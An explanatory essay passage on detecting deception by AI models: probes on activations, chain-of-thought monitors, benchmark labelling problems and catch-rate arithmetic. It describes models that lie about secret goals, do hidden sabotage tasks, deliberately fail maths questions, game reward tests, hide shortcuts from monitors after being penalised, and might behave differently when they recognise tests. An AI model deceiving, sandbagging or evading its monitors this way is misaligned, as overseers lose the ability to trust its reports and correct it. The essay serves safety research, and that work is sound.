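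NeurIPS, which worked with Pangram on its analysis, rejected 178 papers outright and asked for evidence, such as earlier drafts, on another 123. The publisher Hachette cancelled the US edition of Mia Ballard's novel *Shy Girl* after Pangram rated it 78% AI-generated, although Ballard denied using AI to write it. *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (Johnston, 2026) reports on other writers who say that detectors wrongly flagged their work.

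A score can still be a good reason to ask questions. The American Association for Cancer Research questioned a peer reviewer whose report Pangram had flagged, and the reviewer admitted using AI. Drafts, notes and revision histories can show how somebody produced a text, which can only be estimated from the finished wording when using a detector.

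## Do these lessons apply to detecting deception by AI models?

A company that runs an AI model can itself record much of how the model produces an answer, whereas a teacher who wants to know how a student wrote an essay has to ask for drafts and notes. The company can save the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before it answers) and its activations (the numbers its neural network computes along the way). Developers hope to use these records to detect when a model is deceiving them.

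Here the model is the generator, and the detector is a monitor that reads the model's answers and actions, its chain of thought or its activations. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve some outcome. Most experiments test for something simpler, a lie, which is a statement the model believes to be false. For example, an AI agent might copy private files while repairing a website, then report that it only made the repair.

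### What the developer has that Willie lacks

A steganalyst almost never has the original of a suspicious picture to compare it with, but a developer can run the same model on the same question again with one detail changed. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in *Telling FIBS*. They kept a question only if the model chose the same answer all ten times, then added a hint that pointed to a different answer. If the model switched, they counted the new answer as a lie, because the earlier runs had shown what it believed.

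Activations can also contain evidence that the text lacks. Suppose two models deny having a secret goal in the same words, but only one has a secret goal. The total variation distance between the texts is zero, so nobody can tell from the text alone which model is lying. But the models' activations may still differ, and the limit on a detector depends on everything it can examine.

Unlike Willie, who has no control over what Alice believes, developers also control what a model learns. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained contrasting beliefs into models to measure how far the models act to earn reward (*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*).

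Finally, developers can keep tests private, much as a watermark's owner keeps its key secret. Some of the scenarios that Hollinsworth and colleagues used are unpublished, so a model is unlikely to have learned them from the Internet.

### Too few confirmed lies

Detectors of hidden messages and synthetic images usually recover from a new method once their designers get examples of it. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers don't have enough examples of strategic deception by AI models that they can label with confidence.

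Researchers usually get a model to lie by instructing it to, or by asking it to play a dishonest character. But a model playing a character may no more be trying to fool anyone than an actor who speaks a false line. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case its false answer is sincere. A model trained to give wrong answers to users with a certain name may have learned only an automatic response to that name.

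In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) examined seven families of models that other researchers had trained to behave deceptively, and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. One model was meant to believe its user was a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. A test can reveal this belief indirectly, for example by having the model translate "I went to the bakery" into French, where the spelling depends on the speaker's gender. The model still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. The researchers' own versions, trained to believe the user was either a man or a woman, used the intended gender in 60% to 78% of cases.

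Wrong labels can also distort a detector's score. In one part of Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Kretschmar and colleagues, a model answers questions about biology and cybersecurity in a harmful context, such as helping to build a weapon. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model knew the right one in harmless contexts. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answers marked as correct, it disagreed with the labels on 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the honest answers. If a third of the supposed lies were honest, a perfect detector would seem to miss a third of them.

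Checking more carefully that a test's examples are lies creates another problem, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A carefully verified test therefore contains only lies that somebody already knew how to find. Livernoche and colleagues' collection of fakes from social media had the same gap, since it left out any fakes that had fooled the researchers.

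### What probes can detect

Early lie detectors didn't need a model's activations. Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues, in *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023), asked a model unrelated yes-or-no questions after a suspected lie and trained a classifier on its replies. The classifier could also flag a model that had been told to lie but hadn't yet lied. So it seems to have detected a disposition to lie, which is useful to know about but isn't evidence that a particular answer is false.

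A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations. The simplest kind compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, trained such probes on a model instructed to be either honest or deceptive while completing simple factual statements. They then tested the probes on more realistic cases of deception, including one in which an AI trader concealed insider trading. They reported that the probes caught at least 96% of deceptive answers, with a 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary harmless answers.

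Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold should have been set so that 1% of innocent answers scored above it, but the code set it so that 1% of the individual tokens in those answers did. Suppose 98 innocent answers have 500 low-scoring tokens each, and two have five high-scoring tokens each. The ten high-scoring tokens are only 0.02% of all tokens, so they hardly affect the threshold, and the detector flags both short answers, giving a false-alarm rate of 2% instead of 1%. After the correction, the catch rate fell from 96% to 73.2% in a test where the model played a role.

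Other tests checked whether probes recognise new kinds of lie. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes several from the original benchmark. In one, the model has to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human. In another, it denies knowing a user's gender. Cooney and colleagues report that Kretschmar and colleagues found that both probes and classifiers based on follow-up questions performed close to chance in many of these settings.

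*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests one reason. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked on the other four, but they did poorly when a model lied to please its user. They also did poorly when a prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that only false statements followed the instruction. Some probes may therefore have learned to detect whether a statement matches what the user expects, which usually coincides with truth in the training examples.

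Cooney and colleagues compared lies that a model tells on instruction with lies that researchers had trained into it. Their 13 trained models had hidden behaviours such as inventing academic citations or deliberately failing mathematics questions. The table gives median results for two probes and an updated version of the 2023 classifier. The team trained the Did-You-Lie probe on the model's answer when it was asked whether it had just lied.

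| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUC, instructed lies | AUC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo's probe | 85% | 52% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 81% | 65% | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 85% | 50% | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Apollo's probe could still rank lies above honest answers to some extent, but the threshold chosen on ordinary chat answers no longer separated the two. Steganalysts see the same mismatch when they test a detector on images from an unfamiliar camera. A different threshold might help, but setting it would require examples of the new lies.

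A language model that read the chain of thought did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 82%. But the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favoured this monitor. They conclude that current detectors can't support a claim such as "this model is at least 95% likely not to have that goal", though they may still help as one tool among several.

### Larger training sets and hidden sabotage

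Four months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results with more data and larger probes. Their training set has 163,016 conversations in 28 groups, and half of the conversations contain a false statement. The conversation itself or common knowledge usually shows that the statement is false, so the researchers didn't need to investigate each model's beliefs. Some of their probes combine activations from many tokens and several layers.

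The researchers tested these probes on AI agents that had a normal task and, in some runs, an instruction to carry out a hidden second one. After each step, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and filled in both answers, "Yes" and "No". If the probe rated "No" as much more like a lie than "Yes", they treated the step as suspicious.

On the SHADE-Arena tasks, the best probe had an AUC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The difference was much larger at a 1% false-alarm rate. For agents based on Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, one type of probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The probes were still improving with more training data when the full training set was used.

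These figures somewhat favour the probes. The researchers chose each threshold using the same runs they tested it on, which a developer can't do in advance. The text monitors saw the agent's actions but not its chain of thought. On a second set of tasks, BashArena, long runs caused false alarms until the researchers asked specifically about "a hidden side task", and a developer may not know which question to ask.

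The team also tested eight models with trained secrets, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. On five of the eight, a probe distinguished false denials of a secret goal from honest denials with an AUC between 0.90 and 0.997. On the two models with a secret about the user's gender, the AUC was 0.81 and 0.83. A simpler method, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No" when asked whether it was truthful, did about as well, with a median AUC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probe.

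The probe's AUC was only 0.63 for the eighth model, which deliberately fails mathematics questions, but rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model failing on purpose. Without the example, the model may not have believed that it had the goal of failing. If so, its denial was not a lie, and the low AUC may not reflect a weakness in the probe.

### Rare sabotage and many steps

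A 1% false-alarm rate is high for an agent that takes many steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, an innocent run of 50 steps would trigger at least one about 40% of the time. If a company's agents took a million steps a day and ten of those steps were sabotage, a probe that caught 90% of them would flag nine, along with about 10,000 innocent steps.

The developer can recheck those steps more easily than Provos and Honeyman could recheck flagged pictures from eBay. Probes take little compute, so the developer can run one on every step and send only the flagged steps to a slower monitor. If the second monitor also caught 90% of sabotage at a 1% false-alarm rate, and its mistakes were unrelated to the probe's, about eight real cases and 100 false alarms would remain, which is few enough for people to check.

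The developer can also pool evidence from many runs, as Willie does with a sender's pictures. All copies of a model have the same weights, so investigators who confirm sabotage in one run learn something about every other copy.

### Models that recognise tests

Error rates measured in tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way in normal use. OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how people will grade or supervise it when the task doesn't mention this. Its researchers found that such reasoning increased across safety tests, capability tests and games. They consider it harmless in itself but think a model needs it to get around monitoring, and they warn that it may not stay visible in the chain of thought.

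Suppose a model would lie in 2% of normal runs, but recognises 90% of tests and never lies in those. A thousand tests would then turn up about two lies instead of 20. The developer would underestimate how often the model lies and have fewer examples for training a detector. Keeping the tests private stops the model from learning them beforehand, but the model might still notice that a test looks artificial.

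Cooney and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could recognise when a lie detector is being tested, tell obvious lies during the test and save harder-to-detect ones for later. The measured catch rate would then be too high. They know of no study of this behaviour.

A model can recognise a test without having a long-term plan. In *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research doubts that recent incidents came from models with such plans. He thinks current models mostly seek reward or a good grade, but warns that a model with a lasting hidden goal could behave exactly the same way.

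### When the detector's signal enters training

Much of a modern model's training is trial and error. The model attempts a task, a grader gives it a reward, and training makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. Sometimes the model finds a shortcut, such as changing a software test so that a broken program passes, which researchers call reward hacking. If the model's chain of thought mentions the shortcut, a monitor can find it, and penalising what the monitor finds seems an obvious remedy.

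In a 2025 study, *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The model learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning and still cheated at a significant rate.

Suppose a task is hard enough that honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.6, while a shortcut always earns 1. A monitor subtracts 0.8 whenever the model's reasoning mentions the shortcut.

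| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.6 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning mentions | 0.2 |
| Shortcut that the reasoning leaves out | 1.0 |

Training favours the unmentioned shortcut. If the monitor could catch a share c of unmentioned shortcuts in some other way, those shortcuts would earn an average reward of 1 − 0.8c, and honest work would earn more once c was above one half. So a penalty can produce either honesty or evasion, depending partly on how much the detector catches. Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave reported both outcomes in their 2025 paper *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion*.

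Google found a similar effect in one of its training runs, which had accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, and signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model.

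If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from 89 to 80. Anyone counting only the mentioned shortcuts would have seen an improvement of about 10% while the problem got worse.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning, and mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. So the penalty probably caused the change, but we can't tell from two small runs how large the effect would be in other models.

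Similar accidents have affected released models. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (2026) found that graders had seen the reasoning of several models during training, including GPT-5.4 mini. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well monitors could read these models' reasoning, but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. It would expect a loss under enough pressure. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward calculation. The error also affected two earlier models, and Anthropic didn't notice it for a long time.

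A program that trains a model against a monitor has the same advantage as a forger with oracle access to a detector. It runs the monitor on many versions of the same behaviour and adjusts the model after each batch according to which ones the monitor penalises. Niels Provos had to work out by hand how to protect OutGuess against the chi-square attack, whereas training finds ways to evade the monitor automatically, even if nobody intends it to.

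OutGuess also shows why the developer might still find the problem. It protected one image statistic but disturbed another in doing so. A model trained to keep shortcuts out of its reasoning may likewise leave evidence of them in its actions or activations. But detectors that look for this evidence work only while they are not used in training.

Neither Cooney and colleagues nor Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on models trained to evade them. Cooney and colleagues deliberately left this out, and regard training models directly against the detectors as an important next step. The results therefore don't show whether probes can durably beat an informed opponent.

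### How well can models hide their reasoning?

Removing a mention of a shortcut is easier than disguising a long calculation. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind. A model had to solve a hard problem in one science, such as chemistry, while appearing to reason about another, such as biology. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to fool the monitor. METR found that Claude and GPT models also struggled to evade monitors.

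The result holds only if the model needs to write out its reasoning. A model that can solve a problem without doing so has no written reasoning to disguise, and Hollinsworth and colleagues note that models are becoming more capable without a chain of thought.

Those tests are also more than a year old, and ability doesn't rise steadily from one model to the next. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control over its chain of thought than any current model. Nobody knew this when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out because CoTControl, the benchmark that measures such control, didn't exist yet.

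Hiding a message for someone else to read is a different skill. The methods that achieve perfect security with a known distribution require the sender to control the random numbers that select each word, and a language model normally doesn't control them. The proofs therefore don't show that a model could hide messages in its own output.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Alice knows she is hiding a message, but a model can mislead people without intending to. Smith and colleagues compare the simplest cases to a stick insect, whose body fools predators without the insect planning it.

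They also discuss a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which decided on each loan. The training data rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The summarising model learned to describe applicants from the other countries in more critical language, so the second copy could still discriminate against them. The summarising model may have learned this habit without representing anything as a lie. In that case, a lie detector could miss it, but comparing loan decisions by nationality would reveal the harm.

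A model's beliefs can also depend on the situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. The model behaved normally with users on the free tier. Their probe detected 94% of the false denials to business customers, at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 2% of denials of the same goal to free users. The researchers suggest that the model may not have believed it had the goal when talking to free users. Finding no deception in one setting therefore can't rule out a hidden goal in another.

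The other major difference is that a developer can change the model as well as watch it. Willie can't make Alice more honest, but a developer who finds a lie can look for its cause in the training data or rewards and retrain the model. Altering a pattern in the activations that reveals lies won't necessarily stop them, though. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) found that a pattern useful for detecting deception may not control it.

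Retraining can also weaken a detector that the developer keeps private. Suppose a detector misses 10% of deceptive models, and a company discards each version the detector flags and trains another. If the cause of the deception remains and each version independently has a 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 deceptive versions passes is about 88%. The company would then have selected a deceptive model that its detector misses, even though it never used the detector's output in training.
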